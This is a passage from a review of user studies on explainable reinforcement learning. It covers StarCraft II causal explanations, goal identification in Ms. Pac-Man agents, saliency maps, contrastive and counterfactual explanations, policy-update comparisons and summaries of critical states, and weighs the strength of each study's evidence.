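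### No measurable gain in trust

At the end, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. None of the four ratings differed significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues correctly report in their introduction that the effect on trust was not statistically significant. In the abstract, however, they list trust as one of three things they measured and write that causal explanations "perform better on these measures", which will mislead anyone who reads only the abstract.

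The researchers suggest that the result was weak because people may need more interaction with an agent before they trust it, or because this agent may not be a trustworthy StarCraft II player. If the agent played badly, people who understood it had no reason to trust it more, so unchanged ratings were the right response. The paper doesn't report how often the agent won, so readers can't tell whether trust should have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

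One of the paper's authors later turned this problem into a general criticism of the field. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, argues that a rise in trust means nothing unless researchers know how trustworthy the system is. He wants experiments to vary the system's quality, give people something to lose, and let them choose whether to rely on the machine. In one such design, people get to know a better and a worse agent, then choose which will do each task without seeing its answer first. The StarCraft II experiment had only one agent, and participants did not have to rely on it.

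The experiment also did not directly test its hypothesis that better understanding promotes trust. Comparing the groups can only show whether explanations promote trust. To link trust to understanding, the researchers would have had to compare each person's prediction score with their trust ratings, and they report no such comparison.

The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest gain in trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies of many kinds of AI systems and found an average correlation of 0.20 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.22). That correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. In an experiment with two equal groups, it corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. A study with 30 people per group would detect a difference of that size only about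 one time in three.

So explainability and trust seem to be weakly correlated. The correlation doesn't show which causes which, and 60 of the 90 studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires, so Miller's criticism applies to the average as well. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) suggests that evidence on transparency and trust is mixed partly because some researchers measure attitudes and others measure behavior. On the evidence so far, people who understand an agent better don't necessarily trust it more.

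### What an action makes possible later

The follow-up on distal explanations began by studying how people explain an agent. Thirty people watched the StarCraft II agent, some of them with explanations, and then wrote 240 explanations of their own. The researchers tagged the ideas in each one. People most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game, such as the number of barracks. References to time were the next most common, especially to a later action that the present one prepares for. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks to train soldiers and attack. But people wrote these explanations on the same page where they had just predicted the agent's next action, which may have made them think about later actions more than they otherwise would.

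Psychologists use the term "opportunity chain" for a sequence in which one event enables a second, which causes a third. For example, a storm leaves water on the road, the water freezes, and the next day someone slips on the ice. A distal explanation adds the enabled action to the causal explanation. Suppose the agent trains a soldier and someone asks why it did not build a barracks. With the older method, the explanation is that training gives the agent more units and that the goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings. The distal explanation adds that the army is below its optimal size of 18 and that training a soldier enables an attack.

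The software predicts the later action with a neural network trained on sequences of play. To find the variables that matter to the choice, it uses a small decision tree as a surrogate, which at least models the agent's choices rather than the game. The tree predicted the agent's next action more accurately than the older equations in all six test environments, with 97.4% accuracy in StarCraft II.

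In the main experiment, 90 people each went through three scenarios and had a different kind of explanation in each. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy base | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a lost unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper gives both figures for causal explanations in the first scenario.)

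Distal explanations beat no explanation in every scenario, but they beat causal explanations significantly only when people worked with the agent. In that scenario, participants had to say what they would do next to help it. Knowing which action makes another possible would plausibly help a partner. But the distal explanations also contained a target number that the causal ones lacked, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from mentioning the later action.

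The results are less encouraging for the original method. Causal explanations had a possible advantage over no explanation only in the fighting scenario, and the strength of that evidence depended on the test. The p-value was .019 when the researchers treated all 120 answers per condition as independent and .056 in a t-test. They did not measure trust.

### Causal graphs learned from play

People had to draw the graphs for both of these methods. *CausalXRL*, published in 2026, learns the arrows from recorded games, although experts still choose the variables. It also no longer attaches actions to the arrows. In MicroRTS, a small strategy game made for research, each side commands many units at once, and an arrow such as "attacking units reduce the enemy's base" only describes what the units are for. The variables are the numbers of units and buildings of each type on both sides.

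For each pair of variables, a statistical model estimates how much one would change if the other were higher and everything else stayed the same. The software draws an arrow if the middle 95% of these estimates are all positive or all negative. A global graph summarizes many games, and a local graph shows the strength of each link at one moment. In one local graph, the agent's barracks increase its ranged units, and its ranged units reduce the enemy's heavy units. The agent then produced a ranged unit, which destroyed a heavy one.

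When the researchers raised the cut-off from 90% to 95%, the global graph lost the arrow from enemy barracks to enemy heavy units, even though barracks produce heavy units in the game. A missing arrow therefore doesn't mean there is no effect. The researchers also caution that the graphs reproduce the agent's behavior but do not show how its network reaches a decision.

Eight experienced players, each with more than seven years of strategy games, tested the graphs. With the local graphs, they correctly answered 8 of 8 questions about what would happen next. Without the graphs, they could look back through the game and see scores for how much each feature mattered, and they got 4 of 8 right. If each player answered one question in each condition, as the totals suggest, four did better with the graph and none did worse. If the graphs made no difference, four such results would all fall in the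 same direction by chance one time in eight. One question asked which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and a player could more or less read the answer off the graph's arrows.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the players gave the local graphs an average of 4.63 for understandability. Their average trust ratings were 4.38 for confidence, 4.00 for predictability and 4.75 for reliability. With eight players, changing one person's answer by one point moves the average by 0.125. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.7, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.6 points either side of the average, so the average predictability rating among similar players could be anywhere from 3.4 to 4.6.

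Ratings from such a small group can show that experienced players find the graphs usable, and their comments can reveal where the graphs confuse people. One player did not understand two negative arrows between the agent's heavy and ranged units until the experimenter explained that they represented a production trade-off. The researchers call the study exploratory and note that it was too small for statistical comparisons. The reliability item, which got the highest trust rating, measured only whether players found the explanations consistent with the agent's strategies. The players also gave no trust ratings for the condition without graphs, so the study cannot show whether the graphs increased their trust.

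## Finding out what an agent is trying to do: explanations as a check on Ms. Pac-Man agents

People can find an explanation clear and still fail to notice that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal. Gyevnar and Towers say noticing matters both before release, when developers need to check that the agent's decisions match what people expect and comply with the law, and after an accident, when investigators need to find out why it acted as it did.

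In principle, people can use explanations to check what an agent is trying to do. An RL agent learns to maximise its reward, so the reward it trained on is in effect its goal. An explanation of its decisions should contain traces of that goal, and a person who reads the explanation should be able to recognise it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could recognise the goal. They trained agents to pursue different goals in the same game and asked 100 people to work out each agent's goal from an explanation.

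### Four goals in one maze

In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a short time, during which the player can eat them too. The researchers trained one agent for each of these goals:

- Eat dots: 1 point for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: 1 point for each pill and each blue ghost.
- Survive: half a point for every time step alive.
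- Lose a life: minus half a point for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

They included the last goal because someone who debugs an agent also has to recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a person.

Participants saw a scene from the game with one explanation and chose among the four goals. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, which gave 400 answers per type. Someone who guessed would be right 25% of the time.

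Two of the explanations concerned the agent's future. One was a video of what the agent had done from a similar scene during training, and the other was a text and chart showing the reward it expected at each of the next 40 time steps. The remaining two, a sentence stating the agent's next action and a saliency map, concerned only that action.

The forecasts come from a method that Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) set out in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*. In their example, a drone can fly down and collect four coins worth 1 point each on successive steps, or fly up and reach a chest worth 4 points at the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up, which look much alike. The method splits each Q-value by time:

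- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81
- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

The split shows that the drone prefers the coins because they arrive sooner. The network produces the split by having one output for each future time step and a last output for everything beyond. Training moves the estimate for three steps from now towards the discounted estimate for two steps from now that the network makes one step later. The outputs add up to the ordinary Q-value, so the agent acts on them, just as the agent in the tank game acts on the values in its reward bars.

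These are the results, with the average ratings that participants gave each explanation on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Goals identified | Confidence | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training clip | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

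The most successful explanation was a recording of the agent playing, without any reasons for its actions. Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a condition without an explanation, and suggest that a plain description of the next action could serve as one. The clips did far better than that kind of baseline. But the study did not compare them with ordinary footage, so we can't tell whether choosing clips from similar scenes helped, or whether people just learn more about a goal by watching the agent pursue it.

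Even the clips worked better for some agents than for others. People recognised the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the dot-eater only 40.5% of the time. They mistook the dot-eater for the hunter in 46 answers and identified it correctly in 41. An agent that crosses the maze eats dots along the way whatever its goal, so a short clip may not distinguish the two. A real tester could watch many clips, which should help when the most common answer is right. With the dot-eater, though, more clips of the same kind might only make people more confident in the wrong answer.

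### What the minus sign gave away

With the forecasts, people were 50.5% accurate at recognising the agent that was trying to die, and averaged about 30% for the other three goals. Towers and colleagues attribute the gap to the sign of the rewards. Only the dying agent's forecasts showed negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus signs without understanding the rest of the chart. The other goals all bring positive rewards, so people had to tell them apart by the size and frequency of the rewards.

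In principle the chart should have allowed this. The survival agent earns half a point at every step, whereas pills and ghosts bring occasional whole points. But people did not even make full use of the minus signs. A participant who looked for them and otherwise guessed among the three remaining goals would have been right about half the time overall, well above the 34.9% that people achieved. The forecasts seem to have contained much more information about the goals than people could get from them. Some participants also wrote that the explanations or the task confused them.

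With the description of the next action, people also appeared to do well on the survival agent, recognising it 46.5% of the time. But they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, when it was right for only 100, and someone who chose it that often at random would have been right on 36% of the survival questions. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe that the agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than to die. A tester with that preference would probably miss an agent that was trying to die.

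### Saliency maps and the stories people tell about them

When people saw saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for every goal. They most often took the dot-eater and the survivor for the hunter, the hunter for the survivor, and the dying agent for the dot-eater. Towers and colleagues argue that a map helps only if the network relies on the parts of the screen that people think matter for a given goal. Otherwise, people will keep making the same mistake. If a ghost is bright on the map, for example, the agent could be fleeing ghosts, hunting them or running into them on purpose.

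The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for consistent errors is weak. If everyone had guessed, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Guessing would also have led about 68 of the 100 participants to get at least one map question right and 5 to get three or four right, and the actual numbers were 67 and 5. The strongest sign of a systematic mistake is that people took the dying agent for the dot-eater in 37 of 100 answers. Guessing would rarely produce so many for one particular wrong answer, but it is more likely to do so for at least one of the twelve possible wrong answers. The safest conclusion is that the maps did not help people identify goals.

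Saliency maps have done better at showing when an agent relies on the wrong information. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time. To create faulty agents, they added "hint pixels" along the top of the screen that encoded the move a strong player would make, and trained agents that learned to copy the hints. Among non-experts who saw the maps, 67.7% recognised that the faulty agent was using the hints, and 58.1% judged the sound agent to be the more robust one. A saliency map suits this task because the fault is in a specific part of the screen, which the map highlights. A person has to infer an agent's goal from the highlighted areas, because a goal has no location.

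Matching a map to a scene is also easier than drawing conclusions from the map. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018), the software hides one object at a time, much as in the tank game, but the maps also show whether each object was good or bad for the agent. Forty people watched five-second clips of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether a set of maps came from the same clip. They were right 61.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half to 65.5% in the second. People can evidently link maps to play, but they can do so without knowing why the agent moved.

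When Iyer and colleagues asked people to predict the agent's next move, those with maps were right 58.0% of the time and those with ordinary screenshots 56.5%, a difference that was not significant. Results varied widely between scenes. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would keep going down towards some dots. In another, the screenshot group did better. The maps were at a slight disadvantage because they left out the maze walls and made objects hard to tell apart. Still, the overall result fits those from the tank game, where maps seemed to draw attention to the agent's behaviour near death without improving predictions.

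Researchers can make the same mistakes as their participants. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of these went beyond where the agent was "looking" and proposed an explanation of what it had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had seen a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

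Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims so that they can be proved wrong. The researcher specifies which object is salient, what this implies the agent has learned to recognise, and how the agent should behave as a result, then changes the game to test the claim. Atrey and colleagues did this with versions of two Atari games in which they could set the position of every object.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The tunnel lights up on saliency maps, but the agent that researchers tested had not learned to aim at tunnels in general. If it had, a tunnel would light up wherever it was in the wall. Instead, the brightness around the tunnel changed markedly when the researchers shifted the wall sideways or mirrored the scene.

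In Amidar, a maze game somewhat like Pac-Man, Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency over 1,000 frames. Moving the enemies closer or farther away also made almost no difference to their saliency. Yet people watching the saliency maps had the impression that enemies became more salient as they came closer, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies.

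The displayed score was also bright on the saliency map throughout the Amidar games. The researchers froze the score, reset it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. Each change reduced the agent's reward by a different amount, yet the score's saliency stayed nearly the same. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but not how the agent used it.

These tests covered only one trained agent per game, and an agent trained differently might well have learned to aim at tunnels. Explanations drawn from a map would still need testing, because a map can be faithful to the network and still lead people to a false account of what the network has learned. Atrey and colleagues conclude that maps are useful for exploring, as a source of hypotheses that researchers then have to test. Someone verifying an agent can therefore use a map to decide which experiments to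 run, but the evidence has to come from the experiments.

### Confident answers and correct ones

After each answer in the goal study, participants said how confident they were. They were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 38% of those were right, compared with 29% of the answers in which they were unconfident or very unconfident. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with the clips, where 60.3% of "very confident" answers were right. It was no guide with the description of the next action, where only 20.8% of "very confident" answers were right, less than guessing would achieve.

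The ratings of the explanations were misleading in a similar way. People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the clips (3.50 against 3.56), but they identified far fewer goals with it. The forecasts received the lowest rating on every scale but produced the second-best accuracy, so a researcher who had collected only ratings would have wrongly chosen the description over the forecasts.

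Towers and colleagues also report that people's ratings of an explanation did not correlate with how well they did with it. The study could have missed a moderate correlation, because with only four questions per explanation, a person's score depends heavily on luck. It also had no attention checks to catch careless answers, which would weaken any correlation further, and it paid everyone the same £5 however many goals they got right. In the earlier study of policy summaries and reward bars, Septon and colleagues paid a bonus of 30 cents for each Pac-Man agent that a participant judged correctly.

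Such results support Gyevnar and Towers's case for objective measures (Towers co-wrote both papers). They argue that ratings measure people's opinions of an explanation but not whether it works for a given purpose, and that the answers may shift with how the question is worded and who answers it. They say researchers should instead measure "actionability", which they define as an explanation's ability to affect what people do. A misleading explanation can affect what people do too, so researchers also need to check whether people reach the right answer. Goal identification allows this because the researchers know which reward each agent trained on and can mark every answer right or wrong.

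The participants' task was easier and more artificial than verification. They chose from four goals, one of which was always correct, whereas a developer knows the intended goal and has to notice any departure from it, including ones nobody has thought of. The participants were also members of the public rather than developers, and the agents sometimes pursued their goals badly, which may have made some goals hard to recognise from any explanation.

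Ratings are still useful. Gyevnar and Towers note that they can indicate whether people would adopt an explanation, and that comparing them with test results reveals people who hold strong but false beliefs about an agent. The poor ratings for the forecasts suggest that these explanations, which contained a lot of information, were hard to use. Ratings may also agree with tests. In *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (2021), most participants said that a condensed account of a whole sequence of actions made the agent's goals easier to understand than an explanation of every step. The Ms. Pac-Man results are consistent with this, since both explanations of the future led to higher accuracy than both explanations of the next action. But without the later test, nobody could have known whether the preference reflected a real advantage, and the same doubt applies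 when doctors report that an explanation helped them.

### What a test of calibrated trust would need

The "trust calibration task" in *ReShap* collects people's trust ratings for clips of a neural network's policy and of a decision tree trained to imitate it, but doesn't compare the ratings with how good each policy is. In Ms. Pac-Man, the tree earned almost exactly the same reward as one of the networks it imitated, so well-calibrated people should trust both about equally. People who trust whatever they see would also rate both about equally, so similar ratings wouldn't show that people's trust was well calibrated.

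The experiment that the paper describes differs from this design. Fifty people worked through four questions with the decision tree and then gave it one trust rating, from "would not rely on this model's decisions at all" to "would fully rely" on them. The printed tree begins by testing feature 13, but the listed questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so participants probably saw a different tree. The features come from a neural network and have no meaning a person could name. Someone could follow rules such as "feature 13 is above 0.81" to the correct action every time without learning whether the agent was chasing ghosts or fleeing them.

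Before comparing trust with reliability, researchers would have to decide what each policy should be reliable at. In *ReShap*'s results for a simulated moon landing, for example, a decision tree agreed with one of the original policies in 78% of situations but earned only 45.6% of that policy's reward. A simple weighted formula agreed in 73% of situations and earned 198.4% of the reward. People should therefore have trusted the tree more than the formula if they wanted a faithful copy, but less if they wanted a safe landing.

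The test would also have to meet Miller's requirements that the policies differ in quality and that people act on their trust. To measure calibration for each decision, researchers would also need to know which decisions were good. The confidence ratings in the goal study come close, because each can be compared with an answer that was right or wrong. But they measure how well people judged their own reading of an explanation, not how much they should have trusted the agent.

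*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations of three Ms. Pac-Man agents, one trained on the game's usual scoring, one to eat energy pills and one to stay alive. Participants saw counterfactual pictures, in which a neural network had altered a scene just enough to make the agent choose another action. For example, if an agent avoids the shortest path to a pill but takes it when the ghost is removed, that suggests it was avoiding the ghost. Participants then chose which agent was better at surviving or at scoring points, and the researchers checked their answers against each agent's measured survival time and score. The pictures helped people recognise the agents' strategies but not choose the right agent for the task.

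## Explaining by contrast: a failing coffee-making agent and an agent that has been updated

When people ask why something happened, they usually have an alternative in mind. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining how RL agents behave, gives the example of a building that catches fire. Someone who asks why it burned usually means why it burned when other buildings in the area did not. The answer would therefore mention a faulty heater that only this building had, but not oxygen, which helped cause the fire but was also present in the other buildings.

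Philosophers call what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, Miller quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule that, roughly, a contrastive explanation should name something that helped cause the fact and had no counterpart in the case of the foil. Such an explanation can be short because it leaves out everything the two cases have in common. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) notes that it is also easier to find, because people only have to look for a difference.

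If a dispatcher asks why the warehouse robot turned right rather than left, the answer should mention only the second parcel, because the robot would have had the first parcel and a charged battery on either route. But if the dispatcher had expected the robot to wait at the junction, the useful answer would be that waiting loses points and delivers nothing. An explanation that compares the action with the wrong alternative can be true and still leave out what the person wanted to know.

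XRL methods often answer a contrastive question with a counterfactual, as in the causal "why not?" answers about the StarCraft II agent. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods for RL only in simple settings such as gridworlds and Atari games. The two main experiments below also used small gridworlds.

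### The world the agent needed

Most people who use an agent can't retrain it, but they may be able to change its surroundings. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a robot that surprises its user by reacting to the colour of a pallet. If the user learns that the colour matters, they can change the pallet instead of the robot's program.

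Their method starts from a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the present state and an action:

Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Some RL agents learn such a model so that they can practise on its predictions, which is often faster than acting in the real environment. The model can also show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, much like the highway videos of Amitai and colleagues. Those videos leave viewers to infer the agent's reasons from the outcomes. Singh and colleagues argue that a user who wanted a particular action already knows or can guess its outcome, and needs to know why the agent didn't take it.

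They therefore trained a reverse world model, which predicts the state that came before:

Pr(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

It learns from the same recordings as the forward model, but in reverse order and without the rewards. Suppose an agent walks past the place where it should have used a stove. The explanation takes four steps:

1. The user names the action they expected, "use the stove".
2. The forward model predicts the result, which is that the agent has coffee.
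3. The reverse model works back from the coffee and the action to a picture of the agent facing a stove.
4. The user compares this picture with the actual scene, where the agent faces an empty floor, and concludes that the stove is missing.

To test the method, the researchers built a kitchen and its surroundings in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent had to gather ingredients and follow a recipe for coffee. The recipes included things like lava, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about making coffee. The researchers trained four agents in worlds that never changed, then moved, blocked or removed an object in each world and recorded the agents' failures.

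Seventy people tried to work out what had gone wrong. All saw a video of each failure and four snapshots from it. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated picture of what the agent had needed. Participants chose one of four objects and one of four phrases for what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right 1 time in 16, or about 6% of the time.

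| What the researchers did | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27.03% | 3.03% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.49% | 33.33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62.16% | 27.27% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.78% | 42.42% |
| All four | 64.86% | 26.52% |

The difference was significant in every scenario (the largest p-value was .006). The explanation helped least in absolute terms when the missing object had no role in the recipe. The agent had presumably learned to depend on the object in some other way, for instance as a landmark, which a person would have little reason to suspect.

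The gains are large, but the experiment was well suited to the method. Singh and colleagues deliberately made the agents brittle by training each one in a single fixed world. The reverse model was trained only on that world, so its pictures would mostly have shown the scene as it was before the change. People with explanations could compare the two scenes, whereas the control group never saw the original. Ordinary screenshots from training might have helped just as much, since clips from training were the most successful explanation in the Ms. Pac-Man study of agents' goals. A third group with such screenshots would have shown whether the reverse model added anything.

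The lists of four candidate objects, one of them correct, also made the task easier than real fault-finding, where people get no such list. Participants did not try to fix the problem, so the experiment doesn't show that people can steer an agent by changing its surroundings. The researchers also warn that the reverse model depends on the agent's experience and may predict poorly if the user wants something very different from what the agent did in training.

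*ACTER* (2024) had a less favourable result. It tested explanations that suggest different earlier actions to avoid a failure, and these did not help non-experts diagnose or correct failures any better than explanations that only identified the actions responsible. This was a harder comparison than Singh and colleagues', whose control group had no explanation. Participants also had to reason about longer chains of events, while those in the coffee study compared two pictures of the same moment.

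In the coffee study, people who received explanations reported a lower workload and took an average of 3.55 minutes per scenario, compared with 3.68 for the control group. The difference in time was not significant. Assuming that all answers are independent, the data are compatible with anything from explanations adding about 0.5 minutes to saving about 0.8. In the hardest scenario, people with explanations took longer (4.37 minutes against 3.80), though this could also be chance.

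Reported trust was also higher with explanations (p = .034), and Singh and colleagues count this as a success. But the agent had failed, or at least worked inefficiently, in every scenario that participants saw. A person who understood that moving one object could make it fail had good reason to trust it less, so higher trust in the agent would be miscalibrated. Participants may instead have been rating the error reports, since one of the questionnaire's statements was "I am wary of the tool". Higher trust in the reports would be reasonable, because they helped participants find the fault.

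### Judging whether an update has helped

People also need to compare an agent with its own earlier version. When users correct an RL agent, its policy changes, and the new policy may be worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked how to show people such a change so they can decide whether to keep it.

Their agent moved around a small grid with coloured balls, lava and an exit. A blue ball was worth 4 points, a green one 2 and a red one −2. The agent lost 3 points for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants watched the agent play and marked the moves they would have made differently. The researchers had trained six policies in advance, and the software then chose one that agreed best with all the corrections so far. Participants went through five such rounds.

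A policy chosen this way tends to look good on the board where the user made the corrections, but it may do badly elsewhere. Here is an invented case. On the correction board, the old policy collects a blue ball in 15 steps, and the new one collects a blue and a green ball in 20. On another board, the new policy also picks up a red ball and walks through lava:

| | Old policy | New policy | Change |
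|---|---|---|---|
| Correction board | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 4 + 2 − 2 = 4 | +1.5 |
| Another board | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 4 − 2 − 3 − 1.5 = −2.5 | −5 |

The researchers compared four ways of announcing an update. The control group read a notice that the agent had changed, and the software adopted the new policy automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new policies play side by side and chose between them. One group watched them on the correction board, another on a random board, and the "salient-contrast" group on the board where the policies' scores differed most, which in the invented case would be the board with the lava.

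The analysis included 280 of the 308 participants. The researchers counted a choice as correct in general if the chosen policy had the higher average score over 18 boards. By this measure, the salient-contrast group chose better than every other group (p = .003 against the correction-board group and p < .0001 against the others). The advantage was largest when the update had made the agent worse. In those cases, people who saw the salient contrast chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the correction board. The second figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the correction board was where a harmful update was most likely to look like an improvement.

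People who watched the correction board were better at judging the agent's performance on it. When the update helped there, they were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the salient-contrast group. They also agreed more strongly that the explanations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55). Overall satisfaction was about the same (4.98 and 4.90), so satisfaction ratings would not have been enough to tell which group was accepting harmful updates.

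The study also measured reliance in a final game, where participants' bonus depended on the score and they could either play themselves or let their agent play. People in the salient-contrast group delegated most often, although the difference was clearly significant only against the random-board group (one-sided p = .02). In the salient-contrast group, those who delegated had better agents than those who did not (p = .006), and the researchers found no such gap in the other groups. This is better evidence of calibrated trust than a questionnaire provides, but it is not conclusive. A gap that is significant in one group and not in others doesn't prove that the groups differ, and whether delegating was wise also depended on how well each person could play.

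The design is of limited use outside the laboratory because the software had to know how many points the user gives each ball, lava tile and step to find the board with the largest difference. With that information, it could have calculated which policy was better on average and told the user. In practice, a developer asks for people's corrections because nobody has written down exactly what they want.

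The most striking board can also be unrepresentative. If the new policy gained 1.5 points on 17 boards and lost 5 on the remaining one, it would average about 1.1 points better, but the salient-contrast rule would show only the loss. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing boards may not work in other settings. They suggest showing the correction board together with the salient one, which would at least reveal that the update has mixed effects. Showing how often each result occurs would probably be safer still.

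### Choosing which moments to show

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, tested an earlier way to save people's time by showing only an agent's most informative behaviour. Septon and colleagues later combined this summary method with reward bars. The software ran a Ms. Pac-Man agent through 50 games and kept the five moments with the largest gaps between the best and worst Q-values, each with some of the play before and after it.

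Forty people then saw summaries of two agents at a time and chose which should play for them, earning a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. The three agents had trained for different lengths of time and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. With highlights, the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.38 times as high as with random clips. For example, if people were right 60% of the time with random clips, they would be right about 78% of the time with highlights. Clips from the start of the game were much worse and especially misleading about the strongest agent, perhaps because it took more risks early on.

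The largest gaps often occur in similar situations, so a summary can show nearly the same moment several times. A second version of the method compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new moment is more important. In an experiment with 48 people, this more varied summary helped them distinguish the two weakest agents, which was the hardest comparison.

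People's confidence was again an unreliable guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, people compared the middle and strongest agents more accurately after watching highlights than after watching random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people don't realise what a short summary leaves out. The method also relies on the agent's own Q-values, so a summary of a poorly trained agent may leave out the situations in which a person would most want to see it.

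Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, made such oversights part of the test. They call a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than taking the best action:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold the researchers choose. This differs from the rule in *HIGHLIGHTS* when only one action is bad. If four actions are worth 10, 9, 9 and 0, the gap between best and worst is 10, but the gap between best and average is only 3. If they are worth 10, 0, 0 and 0, the gaps are 10 and 7.5. The rule of Huang and colleagues therefore gives more weight to moments when few actions will do.

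A person checks the agent's critical states for mistakes before deciding whether to use it. If a self-driving car treats stopping at an empty crosswalk as critical, it has learned something wrong. If its critical states include pedestrians on crosswalks but none crossing elsewhere, a passenger should be ready to take over when someone crosses away from a crosswalk.

Sixty people took part in a test of this with two simulated cars. One car had trained for less time and crashed slightly more often, once per 640 time steps instead of once per 700. For each car, participants saw ten critical states, ten random states or a minute of driving, then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Those who saw critical states said they would be significantly more likely to take control from the worse car than from the better one (p = .001). The other groups showed no significant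 difference. The critical-states group was also less inclined to intervene overall. Its trust ratings favoured the better car, but not significantly, so stated intentions to take control were the more sensitive measure.

In an earlier experiment with the video game Pong, the 72 participants reacted strongly when a critical state showed the agent making a wrong move, but their trust did not fall significantly when an important state was missing from the set. To notice an omission, people must know the task and guess what else the agent would have treated as critical. Huang and colleagues regard this responsibility and mental burden as the main drawback of their approach, which saves time by showing fewer states.

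### Are shorter answers better?

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested short answers directly. Programmers write a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent's goals and the possible ways of achieving them as a tree, along with the conditions for each option and any preferences between options. The agent doesn't learn by trial and error. Software can read the reasons for an action off the tree instead of reconstructing them from a neural network.

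In his example, an office agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" has six parts:

- It wants kitchen coffee.
- It has its own card.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann, a colleague with a coffee machine, is not in her office.
- It prefers its own card to a colleague's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

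An explanation of why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's needs only two parts: the agent has its own card, and it prefers to use it. The other four parts of the full explanation apply equally to fetching a colleague's card. Winikoff's software finds the point in the tree where the two actions diverge and drops the shared goals and conditions above it.

He generated 1,000 random trees and compared the two kinds of answer. When full answers had more than ten parts, the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length however long the full answer was. Contrastive answers therefore shorten explanations most for complicated agents, where people most need shorter explanations.

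People did not consistently prefer the shorter, contrastive answers. Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone in three situations each. They preferred the contrastive answer in two situations and the full answer in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. People who received contrastive answers throughout the survey rated the answers' quality and level of detail about the same as those who received full answers.

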